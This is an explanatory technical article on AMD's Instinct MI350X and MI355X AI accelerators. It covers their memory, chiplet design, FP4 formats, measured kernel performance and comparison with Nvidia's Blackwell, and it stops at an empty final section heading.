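# AMD Instinct MI350 series: the MI350X and MI355X accelerators

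## What are the MI350X and the MI355X?

The AMD Instinct MI350 series is a family of data-centre accelerators, chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The American chip designer AMD launched it on 12 June 2025. The two main products are the MI350X, for air-cooled servers, and the MI355X, for liquid-cooled ones. Both use AMD's CDNA 4 chip design and compete mainly with the Blackwell chips of Nvidia, the market leader. AMD released a successor, the MI455X, in July 2026. ServeTheHome (2026), a server hardware publication, lists it with 432 GB of memory, compared with 288 GB in the MI350X and MI355X.

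### Arithmetic and memory

An accelerator works beside an ordinary processor and takes over the parts of a program that repeat similar calculations many times. These chips are also called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. In a language model, most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, the model's weights, by other numbers that represent the text. The arithmetic is simple, but supplying the weights is harder because a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the accelerator's processor and connect to it over thousands of wires. The MI350X and MI355X each have eight stacks of HBM3E, the fifth of six HBM versions introduced by 2026.

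A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches a block of weights and applies it to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each new token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes decode as memory bound, meaning that the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. The problem has grown with each generation of hardware. According to the paper, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

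*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the size of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, as 140 GB in a 16-bit format. An MI355X reads its memory at up to 8 TB/s, so reading all the weights once takes at least 17.5 milliseconds. Ordinary decoding does this for every token, so a single user of one chip can get at most about 57 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is.

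Serving many users together helps because one read of the weights can produce a token for each of them. The MI355X has a peak 16-bit speed of 2.5 quadrillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second, so it can do about 310 operations for each byte it reads. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and requires two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition, so about 310 users have to share each read before arithmetic becomes the limit. Shorter number formats hardly change this count, because halving the bits doubles both the chip's peak speed and the number of weights per byte.

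Batching does nothing for the KV cache, though. This is the store of intermediate results ("keys" and "values") for the text so far, which saves the model from recomputing them at every step. Each request has its own. Patel and Singh give its size, for 16-bit numbers, as

$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times 2 \text{ bytes}$$

where L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the length of the vector that each head stores, and n the number of tokens. The first 2 counts keys and values; the last is the two bytes of a 16-bit number. For Llama 3 70B the cache comes to 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. An accelerator with 192 GB, the size of AMD's earlier MI300X, has 52 GB left after loading this model, which is room for one text of the longer kind. With 288 GB there is room for three. Long answers are costly in bandwidth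 too: as *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV-cache management, points out, the space grows in proportion to the text but the total reading does not, because every decode step goes through the cache again.

### What a peak figure counts

Chip makers advertise peak throughput, the most floating-point operations per second that a chip could do at its maximum clock speed. They calculate this figure rather than measure it. AMD's white paper on CDNA 4 lists 8,192 operations per clock cycle on eight-bit numbers (FP8) for each compute unit, the repeated processing block of the chip. With 256 compute units running at 2.4 billion cycles per second, the peak is 5.03 petaFLOP/s (5.03 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second). The peak on four-bit numbers (FP4) is twice that.

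Structured sparsity often doubles headline figures again. In the usual 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The hardware skips the zeros, but the advertised speed counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. The weights must first be pruned into this pattern, and AMD's hipSPARSELt library includes tools for doing so. Pruning removes half of the numbers, but the rest need position markers, so an eight-bit matrix shrinks to 62.5% of its original size. *Execution-Centric Characterization of FP8 Matrix Cores, Asynchronous Execution, and Structured Sparsity* (2026), a study of AMD's older MI300A, found that the benefit of sparsity depends on the context in which it is used. Patel and Singh warn that vendors' headline numbers typically assume sparsity, and they compare chips on dense figures, which exclude it. Only the dense figures are relevant to a model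 that hasn't been pruned.

### The launch and AMD's aims

AMD's current line began in late 2023 with the MI300X, which has 192 GB of memory, 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth and a power limit of 750 watts. At the Computex trade show in June 2024, AMD committed to releasing a new accelerator every year: the MI325X in late 2024, the MI350 series in 2025 and the MI400 series in 2026. It has broadly kept to this schedule, though some specifications slipped. AMD first announced the MI325X with 288 GB of memory, but the finished product has 256 GB, with 6 TB/s of bandwidth and a power limit of 1,000 watts. The MI350 series came slightly early. When AMD (2024) launched the MI325X, it expected the series in the second half of 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* (2025) reported that shipments had begun the month before the June launch. Two AMD engineers, Michael Floyd and Michael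 Steffen, presented the design in more depth on 26 August 2025, according to the programme of Hot Chips (2025), an annual conference on processor design.

In its launch press release, AMD (2025) claimed a fourfold increase in AI compute over the previous generation and a 35-fold increase in inference (running trained models). The fourfold figure compares the MI355X's peak of about 10 petaFLOP/s on four-bit numbers with the older chips' 2.6 petaFLOP/s on eight-bit numbers, because the older chips have no four-bit mode. The gain is 1.9-fold when both generations use eight-bit numbers.

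The 35-fold figure comes from an AMD test on Llama 3.1 405B, with prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 1,024. AMD set a response limit of 60 milliseconds and loaded each eight-GPU system as heavily as the limit allowed. The MI300X system handled one request at a time, and the MI355X system handled 64 (the footnote prints "64ms", evidently a slip). Most of the ratio comes from this difference in simultaneous requests, though the MI355X system also ran in FP4 and the MI300X system in FP8. A looser limit would probably have shrunk the ratio considerably. AMD had already forecast "up to 35x" in June 2024, a year before it ran this test. The test does show how the extra memory is useful. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts this model's KV cache at 500 KB per token. At that rate, 64 such requests take up about 1.1 TB, nearly half of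 the 2.3 TB on an eight-GPU board.

AMD's other stated aims were openness and energy efficiency. Openness here means industry-standard boards and networking, along with ROCm, AMD's mostly open-source software stack. AMD reported a 38-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of its AI training and scientific computing nodes over five years, exceeding its 30-fold goal, and set a new goal of a 20-fold improvement for whole racks between 2024 and 2030. TechInsights' *MI350 Series Marks AMD's Push for a Larger Slice of AI* (2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to be a strong alternative to Nvidia rather than the outright leader. Valle (2025), in *Advancing AI 2025 Event*, placed more emphasis on the open software, which AMD was expanding partly by buying companies.

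### One design, two products

The MI350X and MI355X have the same silicon and memory. The specifications below come from AMD's product pages for both accelerators and from its white paper. The last row is peak FP4 speed divided by power.

| | MI350X | MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units | 256 | 256 |
| Transistors | 185 billion | 185 billion |
| Memory | 288 GB HBM3E | 288 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
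| Maximum clock | 2.2 GHz | 2.4 GHz |
| Peak 16-bit speed, dense | 2.3 petaFLOP/s | 2.5 petaFLOP/s |
| Peak FP8 speed, dense | 4.6 petaFLOP/s | 5.0 petaFLOP/s |
| Peak FP4 speed, dense | 9.2 petaFLOP/s | 10.1 petaFLOP/s |
| Board power | 1,000 W | 1,400 W |
| Cooling | Air | Direct liquid |
| Peak FP4 speed per GPU watt | 9.2 teraFLOP/s | 7.2 teraFLOP/s |

On paper, the MI355X is a poor trade of power for speed. Its peak speed is 9% higher than the MI350X's, exactly the ratio of the two clocks, but it draws 40% more power. The trade looks even worse for decode because the two chips have identical memory, so a service limited by memory bandwidth would have the same maximum speed on either.

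The peak figures probably understate the difference in performance between the two chips. They assume that each chip runs at its maximum clock, but heavy matrix arithmetic can push a chip to its power limit before it reaches that speed. In that case, the MI355X's extra 400 watts would let it stay closer to its maximum clock than the MI350X can. The specifications alone do not show how large this effect is.

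### Power, cooling and racks

Density is the stronger argument for the MI355X. Both products are modules mounted in groups of eight on a standard baseboard, with direct links between them. The MI350X has the same 1,000-watt limit as the MI325X and fits servers built for it, so an owner can upgrade without new racks or plumbing. ServeTheHome's *AMD Dives Deep on CDNA 4 Architecture and MI350 Accelerator* (2025) extends this claim to servers for the MI300 generation. That is less certain because the MI300X drew 750 watts, so replacing eight of them with MI350Xs adds 2 kW. AMD advises customers to check power and cooling limits with the server's manufacturer.

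Air cooling needs large heatsinks and room for airflow. AMD's air-cooled rack holds up to eight servers, or 64 MI350Xs, within a power budget of 120 or 130 kW. Liquid cooling carries heat away through cold plates, which take much less space, so a liquid-cooled rack holds 96 or 128 MI355Xs, depending on the height of the trays. The 128-GPU version needs a 200 kW supply, of which the accelerators can draw 179 kW.

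AMD gives this rack a peak of 2.57 exaFLOP/s in FP4. A small note in AMD's rack diagram confirms that this figure assumes sparsity, which raises the peak of each GPU from 10.1 to 20.1 petaFLOP/s. Without sparsity, the rack's 128 GPUs have a combined peak of about 1.29 exaFLOP/s. It is doubtful that customers can use the higher rate. The white paper lists a sparse FP4 mode, but AMD's product page for the MI355X gives sparse speeds for 16-bit and FP8 arithmetic and none for FP4, and a later brochure for a smaller card with the same design marks FP4 sparsity as not applicable.

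Sparsity doubles the peak speed of both racks, so it does not affect the comparison between them. The MI355X rack has about 2.2 times the peak speed of the MI350X rack, nearly all because it has twice as many GPUs. The order of the two products reverses per kilowatt of rack supply, with about 6.4 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4 for the liquid-cooled MI355X rack and 4.5 to 4.9 for the air-cooled MI350X rack. This measure somewhat overstates the MI355X's advantage, since 64 MI350Xs draw at most 64 kW and their rack may never use its full power budget. But it would matter to an operator who pays for floor space and power connections by the rack. AMD similarly argues that more performance per rack lowers the total cost of ownership, the sum of hardware, power, hosting and financing costs.

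An operator with limited electricity, plenty of floor space and existing air-cooled halls has good reason to prefer the MI350X. ServeTheHome's *AMD MI350 and CDNA 4 Architecture Launched with ROCm 7* calculated that the dense 128-GPU rack needs 48 rack units of height for sixteen two-unit trays plus host computers, and noted that racks this tall often require changes to the facility. The 128 GPUs work as sixteen groups of eight rather than as a single machine, and traffic between groups goes over a slower network.

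### The MI350P card

On 7 May 2026, AMD (2026) announced the MI350P, an add-in card for the PCIe slots of ordinary air-cooled servers. It is meant for the many companies that have neither liquid cooling nor servers that can power eight 1,000-watt modules. ServeTheHome's *AMD Intros Instinct MI350P Accelerator* describes it as essentially half of an MI350X and AMD's first Instinct PCIe card since the MI210 of 2022. AMD built a smaller chip for it instead of reusing defective large ones. The AMD brochure lists 128 compute units, 144 GB of HBM3E at 4 TB/s and a peak of 4.6 petaFLOP/s in FP4. The card draws 600 watts, which is more than half of the MI350X's 1,000 watts and the most that the PCIe standard permits, or 450 watts in a reduced mode.

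AMD published estimates of the MI350P's delivered speed alongside its peak speeds, which it had not done when it launched the MI350X. According to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P*, the card delivers 2.3 petaFLOP/s in FP4, half of its peak, and 1.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8, about two thirds of its peak. Moving from FP8 to FP4 therefore makes the card 1.5 times as fast, not twice as fast as the peaks imply. Delivered memory bandwidth is much closer to its peak, at 3.6 of 4 TB/s.

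A server holds up to eight cards with a combined 1,152 GB of memory, but the cards lack the direct links of the larger products and communicate over PCIe at 128 GB/s. ServeTheHome concludes that eight cards suit eight separate models better than one large model spread across all of them. A system that AMD and the hardware company Liqid announced in December 2026 follows that pattern. EconoTimes' *AMD, Liqid Announce Shared MI350P System for On-Premises AI Research* (2026) reports that one card produced 4,653 tokens per second on a model of about 7 billion weights, and 20 cards produced about 89,000, or 19 times as many. Scaling is easy at that size because a single card can hold many copies of the model.

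## How does the chip work, and how much of its peak speed can programs reach?

### Eight compute dies on two base dies

The MI350X and MI355X are each a package of smaller chips, or dies. Eight accelerator complex dies (XCDs) do the computing. They sit on two much larger I/O dies (IODs), which hold a shared cache, the memory controllers and the links to other chips. Eight stacks of HBM3E memory sit beside the I/O dies. AMD's white paper shows two I/O dies, although an early account, Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement*, counts four, which was the layout of the older MI300X.

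TSMC makes the XCDs on N3P, one of its 3-nanometre processes, and the IODs on the older N6. Alan Smith, chief architect of AMD's Instinct GPUs, explained the split in an interview with Chips and Cheese, *AMD's Freshly-baked MI350* (2025). Arithmetic circuits become much smaller and more efficient on a newer process. Cache memory and the circuits that send signals off the die gain much less, and these fill most of an IOD. N6 is also mature, so TSMC can make large dies on it with few defects.

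Each XCD has 36 compute units, and AMD enables 32 of them. The four spares let AMD use dies with small defects. Using 32 units also suits AI models, because many of their matrices have power-of-two dimensions and divide evenly among the units. The MI300X has 38 active units per XCD, so the total fell from 304 to 256, but each new unit does twice as much low-precision matrix arithmetic per clock cycle. AMD fitted this into the same 110 square millimetres per XCD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD discloses how the Instinct MI355X doubled per-CU throughput* (2026). It saved part of the area by letting number formats share circuits wherever the extra power was acceptable.

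Merging four IODs into two saved power. Data now cross fewer boundaries between dies, and AMD used the space freed by removing the crossing circuits to widen the data paths. A wider path can carry data at the same rate with a lower clock speed and voltage, and the energy per bit falls with the square of the voltage. AMD claims 1.3 times the MI300X's memory read bandwidth per watt, which leaves more of the power budget for arithmetic.

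By default, the chip spreads data over all eight memory stacks, so about half of all reads cross the one remaining boundary, between the two IODs. At full memory speed, these reads total about 4 TB/s, within the connection's 5.5 TB/s, but ServeTheHome notes that memory attached to the other IOD takes longer to respond. Operators can avoid this delay by splitting the memory into two 144 GB pools, so that each XCD uses only the stacks on its own side. They can also divide the chip into as many as eight small GPUs, one per XCD.

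### From memory to the compute units

Each HBM3E stack has a 1,024-bit connection that carries 8 gigabits per second on each wire. Eight stacks therefore deliver 8 × 1,024 × 8 / 8 = 8,192 gigabytes per second, which AMD rounds to 8 TB/s.

Data from the stacks first pass through the Infinity Cache, which is in the IODs and serves all XCDs. They then pass through the L2 cache of one XCD, which serves its 32 compute units. Inside a compute unit, they go to a small L1 cache or a local memory that AMD calls the local data share. The caches fill automatically, but the local memory holds only what a program puts there. The table lists the sizes.

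| Level | Size of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 36 GB | 8 | 288 GB |
| Infinity Cache | 256 MB | 1 | 256 MB |
| L2 cache | 4 MB | 8 | 32 MB |
| L1 cache | 32 KB | 256 | 8 MB |
| Local memory | 160 KB | 256 | 40 MB |

Memory bandwidth is much higher closer to the compute units. Each L2 cache can supply 2,048 bytes per clock cycle, so the eight together reach about 39 TB/s at 2.4 GHz. Each local memory supplies 256 bytes per cycle, for a total of 157 TB/s. A fast program therefore fetches each number from HBM as few times as possible and reuses it from memory near the compute units.

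An AMD blog post on FP8 matrix multiplication shows why the local memory had to grow from the MI300X's 64 KB. In the best kernel (a program that runs on the accelerator) from its comparison of block sizes, each compute unit calculates a block of 256 × 256 results. The unit loads a piece of 256 × 128 numbers from each input matrix. At one byte per number, the two pieces take up 64 KB. The next pair has to load while the unit multiplies the current one, so the kernel needs 128 KB, which fits only in the new local memory.

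### Where the peak speeds come from

Each compute unit has four matrix cores. One of their FP8 instructions multiplies a 32 × 64 block by a 64 × 32 block, which takes 65,536 multiplications and as many additions. The instruction occupies a core for 64 cycles, so each core does 2,048 operations per cycle and each unit does 8,192. This rate gives the MI355X its FP8 peak of 5.03 petaFLOP/s. In FP4 and FP6, each unit does twice as many operations per cycle, 16,384 (the white paper's table misprints this as 16,834). Running six-bit numbers as fast as four-bit ones took extra circuitry. Smith said AMD accepted the extra circuitry because it thought FP6 might be useful for training as well as inference.

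### Four-bit numbers with a shared scale

An FP4 number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so its magnitude can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Most weights must be rescaled before these few values can represent them usefully. The industry-standard MXFP4 format gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale factor, which is always a power of two.

The standard rule for choosing the scale, as averne, in *Fused mxfp4 quantization & matmul kernel on the AMD MI355X*, describes it, starts from the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest magnitude. Dividing this by 4, the largest power of two in FP4, gives the scale. Suppose that the largest number in a block is 1.30. The power of two is 1, so the scale is 0.25. Four numbers from the block then change as follows:

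| Original | Divided by 0.25 | Nearest FP4 number | Value after multiplying back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 5.2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| −0.70 | −2.8 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 0.33 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The three larger numbers are off by 7 to 15%, and the smallest has been rounded to zero. Outliers cause larger errors. If the block also contained a 13, the scale would rise to 2, −0.70 would become −1 and 0.33 would become zero. With small blocks, an outlier affects only the 31 other numbers in its block, whereas older FP8 methods used one scale for a whole matrix.

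The scale takes eight bits, so a block needs 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 GB in a 16-bit format to about 37 GB. The matrix cores apply the scales as part of the multiplication, so scaling needs no extra instructions. One instruction scales and packs two 16-bit numbers, so converting a block to the format takes only sixteen of them, plus the work of finding the scale.

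Because the chip runs FP6 as fast as FP4, programs can use FP6 to recover some of the accuracy lost with FP4. AMD's *MXFP6 and MXFP4 Mixed Precision for Accelerating Dense LLMs* reports tests in which a model's weights stayed in MXFP4 but its activations, the intermediate numbers that the weights multiply, were in MXFP6. This recovered accuracy in some workloads and kept throughput within 2–3% of pure MXFP4's.

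### What AMD gave up

AMD made room for the extra low-precision arithmetic partly by reducing the chip's speed in double precision (FP64), the 64-bit format used in scientific simulation. Each compute unit now does 128 FP64 matrix operations per cycle, half as many as in the MI300X. The chip also has fewer compute units, so its peak FP64 matrix speed fell from 163.4 to 78.6 teraFLOP/s. The matrix cores are now no faster in FP64 than the vector units, which do ordinary element-by-element arithmetic and lost only 4% of their FP64 speed. For the MI300 generation, AMD had designed one XCD for both AI and supercomputers such as El Capitan. ServeTheHome saw CDNA 4 as a move away from that balance and towards AI.

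AMD removed hardware support for TF32, a shortened 32-bit format for AI training. Programs that use TF32 can emulate it with 16-bit BF16 arithmetic or run in full 32-bit precision at 157 teraFLOP/s. Smith argued that BF16 can replace TF32 in most models and runs much faster. This trade seems sensible for language models, but the MI355X would be slower than the chip it replaced for a laboratory that depends on FP64 matrix arithmetic.

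### Links inside a server

Every GPU in an eight-GPU server has a direct link to each of the other seven. A link is 16 bits wide and runs at 38.4 gigabits per second on each wire, so any two GPUs can exchange

$$16 \times 38.4 / 8 = 76.8 \text{ GB/s in each direction}$$

The seven links together carry 538 GB/s in each direction, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*. AMD advertises 1,075 GB/s, which counts both directions. An eighth connection uses PCIe to reach the host processor and the network.

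A GPU reaches the full 538 GB/s only when it communicates with all seven neighbours at once. This suits work that splits a model evenly across the server's GPUs, with each GPU sending results to all the others. A transfer between two GPUs is about 100 times slower than reading local HBM, unless software routes part of the data through other GPUs.

### Measured speed

*Posts by Ben Sander*, on AMD's ROCm blog, distinguishes a GPU's theoretical peak speed from two measured speeds. The "max-achievable" speed is the best sustained result over a range of matrix sizes, and the "typical attained" speed comes from a set of sizes fixed before the test. Measured speed is well below the peak even for plain matrix multiplication. AMD's tuned library, hipBLASLt, reaches about 2,750 teraFLOP/s in FP8 on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and 3,130 on 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, which are 55% and 62% of the MI355X's peak.

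In AMD's blog post, changing how a matrix multiplication kernel uses the hardware makes it about 2,000 times faster, with the same arithmetic throughout. The first version, a textbook kernel, runs at 1.15 teraFLOP/s, or 0.02% of the peak. Using the matrix cores and the local memory raises this to 30 teraFLOP/s, and loading data in wider pieces straight into local memory raises it to about 500. Loading the next pieces during the multiplication and rearranging the local memory bring it to 1,166, and larger blocks bring it to 2,288.

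Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, is even harder to run near peak speed. In *ZYFA*, Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026) tested it on the MI355X at the AI company Zyphra, using AITER (AI Tensor Engine for ROCm), AMD's library of ready-made inference kernels, as the baseline. AMD tunes kernels in AITER and then builds them into ATOM, its engine for serving models, according to AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark*. On random inputs of about 32,000 tokens, AITER's attention kernels reached 49% of peak in BF16 and 39% in FP8. The chip's peak speed in FP8 is twice its peak in BF16, but attention ran only about 1.6 times as fast.

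### Why attention gains less from FP8

Attention has two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them. The first multiplies a query vector for each token by the key vectors of earlier tokens to produce scores. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the second multiplication uses the weights to average the value vectors. The softmax needs an exponential for every score. The matrix cores cannot calculate exponentials, so the softmax runs on the vector units, where FP8 does not speed up the exponentials.

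Anthony and colleagues counted the cycles for a block of 32 queries and 128 keys, with vectors of 128 numbers. The two multiplications take a matrix core 2,048 cycles in BF16 and 1,024 in FP8. The vector unit processes the block's 4,096 scores in 64 batches of 64. Each batch takes 2 cycles for a multiply-add, 8 for the exponential and 4 for the conversion to FP8. The total is 14 × 64 = 896 cycles, compared with 768 in BF16, where the conversion is faster. AMD writes in its white paper that it doubled the speed of exponentials and similar functions to help attention. The Zyphra measurements don't support this, because an exponential still takes four times as long as a multiply-add, the same ratio as on earlier AMD chips.

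A kernel can hide the time the softmax takes by running it for one group of threads while the matrix core works for another. This is easy in BF16, where the softmax takes 768 cycles and the matrix work takes 2,048. In FP8 the overlap has to be almost perfect. AITER's kernel falls well short of that, leaving its matrix cores idle for 31.7% of the time while the softmax runs.

Overlap is also harder to program on the MI355X than on Nvidia's recent chips, where the hardware tracks unfinished matrix instructions and signals when a result is ready. A matrix instruction on the MI355X keeps running while the same threads issue others, and without this tracking, a program that reads the result too early gets wrong numbers. The programmer has to put enough other instructions, in the right order, between the matrix instruction and the read, which often means writing assembly code.

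### The clock under load

The peak figures assume 2.4 GHz, and the MI355X does not hold that speed during heavy matrix work. Anthony and colleagues ran loops of nothing but matrix instructions on all 256 compute units for about 2.5 seconds. These are the results for the faster of the two instruction shapes they tried:

| Format | Sustained clock | Sustained speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
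| BF16 | 1.92 GHz | 1.99 petaFLOP/s | 79% |
| FP8 | 2.20 GHz | 4.60 petaFLOP/s | 91% |
| FP4 | 1.91 GHz | 7.86 petaFLOP/s | 78% |

With the other shape, which the attention kernels use for their main multiplications, the clock was 2.07 GHz in FP8 and 1.71 GHz in BF16. The clock was 2.39 GHz with vector work alone.

Board power stayed between 1.25 and 1.31 kW in the matrix loops, below the 1.4 kW cap, so the cap did not hold the clock down. The evidence suggests that a fast-acting limit on electrical current did, though AMD's monitoring tool does not identify it. An MI350X would exceed its 1 kW limit at the same clocks, so the MI355X's higher power limit probably does give it a speed advantage that the peak figures do not include.

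The clock speed also depends on the data being processed, because each bit that flips between 0 and 1 draws current. The same FP8 loop ran at 2.34 GHz when its inputs never changed and at 1.91 to 1.97 GHz on random bits. Benchmarks on artificial data are therefore a poor guide to speed on real models.

### What rewritten kernels recover

Zyphra's own kernels, called ZYFA, speed up the softmax by approximating its exponential. The bit pattern of an FP8 number, read as a whole number, rises by 8 each time the value doubles, so 1, 2 and 4 have the patterns 56, 64 and 72. A kernel can therefore get the pattern of a power of two by multiplying the exponent by 8 and adding 56. For 2<sup>−3</sup> this gives 32, which is exact. Between powers of two the result is approximate, but one multiply-add and one conversion replace the exponential, which cuts the softmax for a block from 896 cycles to 384.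 Two groups of threads take turns on the matrix core, following an instruction order fixed in assembly code. The matrix cores are then busy 86% of the time in the main loop.

On random inputs of 32,000 tokens, the FP8 kernel for standard attention reached 53% of peak, 1.37 times the speed of AMD's AITER. On data from real models, with 16,000 tokens of text, ZYFA's gain was smaller for Mistral-7B (1.16 times AITER's speed) and Qwen3-8B (1.17 times). It was 1.76 times as fast as AITER on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, partly because AITER had no FP8 assembly kernel for that model's form of attention and fell back on a kernel that uses an older instruction, which runs at half the speed.

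On Mistral-7B, ZYFA lost much of its savings in cycles to a lower clock speed. The chip ran at 1.63 GHz with ZYFA and 2.11 GHz with AITER. ZYFA was only 16% faster, which implies that it needed about a third fewer cycles. ZYFA keeps the matrix cores busier. It also preserves small attention weights that AITER rounds to zero, and processing zeros flips fewer bits. At 1.63 GHz, even a perfect FP8 kernel would reach only 68% of the advertised peak, so better software can close only part of the gap to that peak.

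ZYFA's more careful rounding cut the error of a single attention step by 62–78% on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. AITER's FP8 kernel also appears to have a timing bug. When a matrix multiplication ran between attention steps, as happens in any real model, 18 of 6,000 runs gave a different answer from the first run on identical inputs, and some of the values were plainly wrong. FP8 attention still distorts a model's predictions with either library. With ZYFA in every layer, the predictions of three models differed from the BF16 version's 24 to 46 times as much as predictions differ between two equally correct BF16 kernels. Most of this difference came from rounding the inputs to eight bits, which no kernel can undo.

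### The cost of separate L2 caches

These attention tests concern prefill. In decode, reading the weights limits the speed, and the division into eight XCDs can cause duplicate reads. Each XCD has a private L2 cache, so when compute units on two XCDs need the same weights, each XCD fetches its own copy from the Infinity Cache or HBM. The usual programming model cannot assign work to a particular XCD, and the hardware spreads neighbouring pieces of work over all eight, although neighbouring pieces often use the same data.

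*FLEET* (Chowdhary, Osama and colleagues, 2026), a study from AMD Research, measured the effect on an MI350X running Qwen3-8B in BF16. One layer has 368 MB of weights, or 46 MB for each XCD, which has 4 MB of L2 cache. Under ordinary scheduling with one request at a time, the L2 caches supplied only 16% of the data that the compute units read.

Fleet gives each XCD an eighth of every weight matrix, and the XCD's compute units all work through that eighth in the same order. The first unit to need a set of weights loads it, and the others find it in L2. Reuse requires several groups of requests that need the same weights, so it begins only at larger batches. At 32 simultaneous requests, the share of data found in L2 rose from 38.9% to 51.0%, and reads from HBM fell by 18%. (The paper's abstract gives a rise from 12% to 54%, which its detailed measurements do not support.) At 64 requests, the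 share rose from 39.0% to 61.4%, and reads fell by 37%. Decoding was 1.27 and 1.30 times as fast, respectively, as with a version that ignored the chiplets.

Fleet also speeds up a single request, but mostly by avoiding separate kernel launches. Serving software normally launches almost 250 kernels per token for this model, while Fleet launches one that stays on the chip. Fleet took 6.7 to 6.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.5 for vLLM, a widely used serving program. A version with one kernel but no chiplet scheduling took 7.8 milliseconds. The comparison puts vLLM at a disadvantage, because Chowdhary and colleagues ran it in a mode that launches every kernel individually, without the recorded launch sequences that reduce this overhead.

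Even Fleet took four times as long as the chip would need to read the model's weights at full memory bandwidth. The model's 36 layers hold about 13 GB of weights, which the chip could read in 1.7 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. At 64 requests, vLLM was faster than Fleet despite the extra launches, because its matrix multiplication kernels were better tuned for large batches.

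## How does the MI355X compare with Nvidia's Blackwell?

Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in two forms. The B200 and the later B300 go into eight-GPU servers like AMD's. The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 are racks of 72 GPUs from the same two generations. The two forms differ mainly in their scale-up domain, the group of GPUs joined by the fastest links. The table gives figures per GPU. Nvidia publishes peak speeds for whole servers and racks, so the table divides them by the number of GPUs.

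| | MI355X | B200 | B300 | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 180 GB | up to 288 GB | 186 GB | up to 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak FP8, dense (petaFLOP/s) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Peak FP4, dense (petaFLOP/s) | 10.1 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Power limit | 1,400 W | 1,000 W | 1,100 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |
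| GPUs in scale-up domain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |

On paper, the MI355X is about 12% faster than the B200 and draws 40% more power. Its clearer advantage is memory. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.49 TB at 4.25 bits each. Eight MI355Xs hold 2.3 TB, which leaves about 800 GB for the KV cache. Eight B200s hold only 1.44 TB, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the model is too big for one B200 server. The B300 removes most or all of AMD's memory advantage and is a third faster than the MI355X in FP4.

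### Dividing a model among GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs at once. Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into pieces, so every GPU does part of every multiplication and the GPUs combine their results at each layer. This gives fast answers when there are few users. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many blocks of weights, or experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Each GPU holds some of the experts, and each token goes to the GPUs that hold the experts it uses.

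Spreading the experts across more GPUs can make decode much faster. A model with 1.6 trillion weights at 4.25 bits each takes up 850 GB. In a large batch, the tokens together use nearly every expert, so each GPU has to read almost all the weights it holds at every step. At 8 TB/s, this takes 13 milliseconds with eight GPUs holding 106 GB each, and 1.5 milliseconds with 72 GPUs holding 12 GB each. Spreading the experts also creates heavy traffic between all the GPUs at every layer. An NVL72 rack carries this traffic over direct links at 900 GB/s in each direction per GPU, as jianyuh (2026) explains in *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, but a group of more than eight MI355Xs has to use a slower network.

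Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, measured how much this helps by comparing the B200 in eight-GPU servers with the GB200 NVL72. The result depends on interactivity, the number of tokens per second each user receives. An operator can raise total throughput by serving more users at once, but each user then gets slower answers. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in a server. At 130, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token, because the batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle well.

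*AMD Advancing AI* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) predicted when the MI355X launched that it could compete with B200 servers on small and medium models, but not with the GB200 NVL72 on the largest ones. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) reports that AMD had no 72-GPU system of its own until the MI455X.

### AMD's claims and commissioned tests

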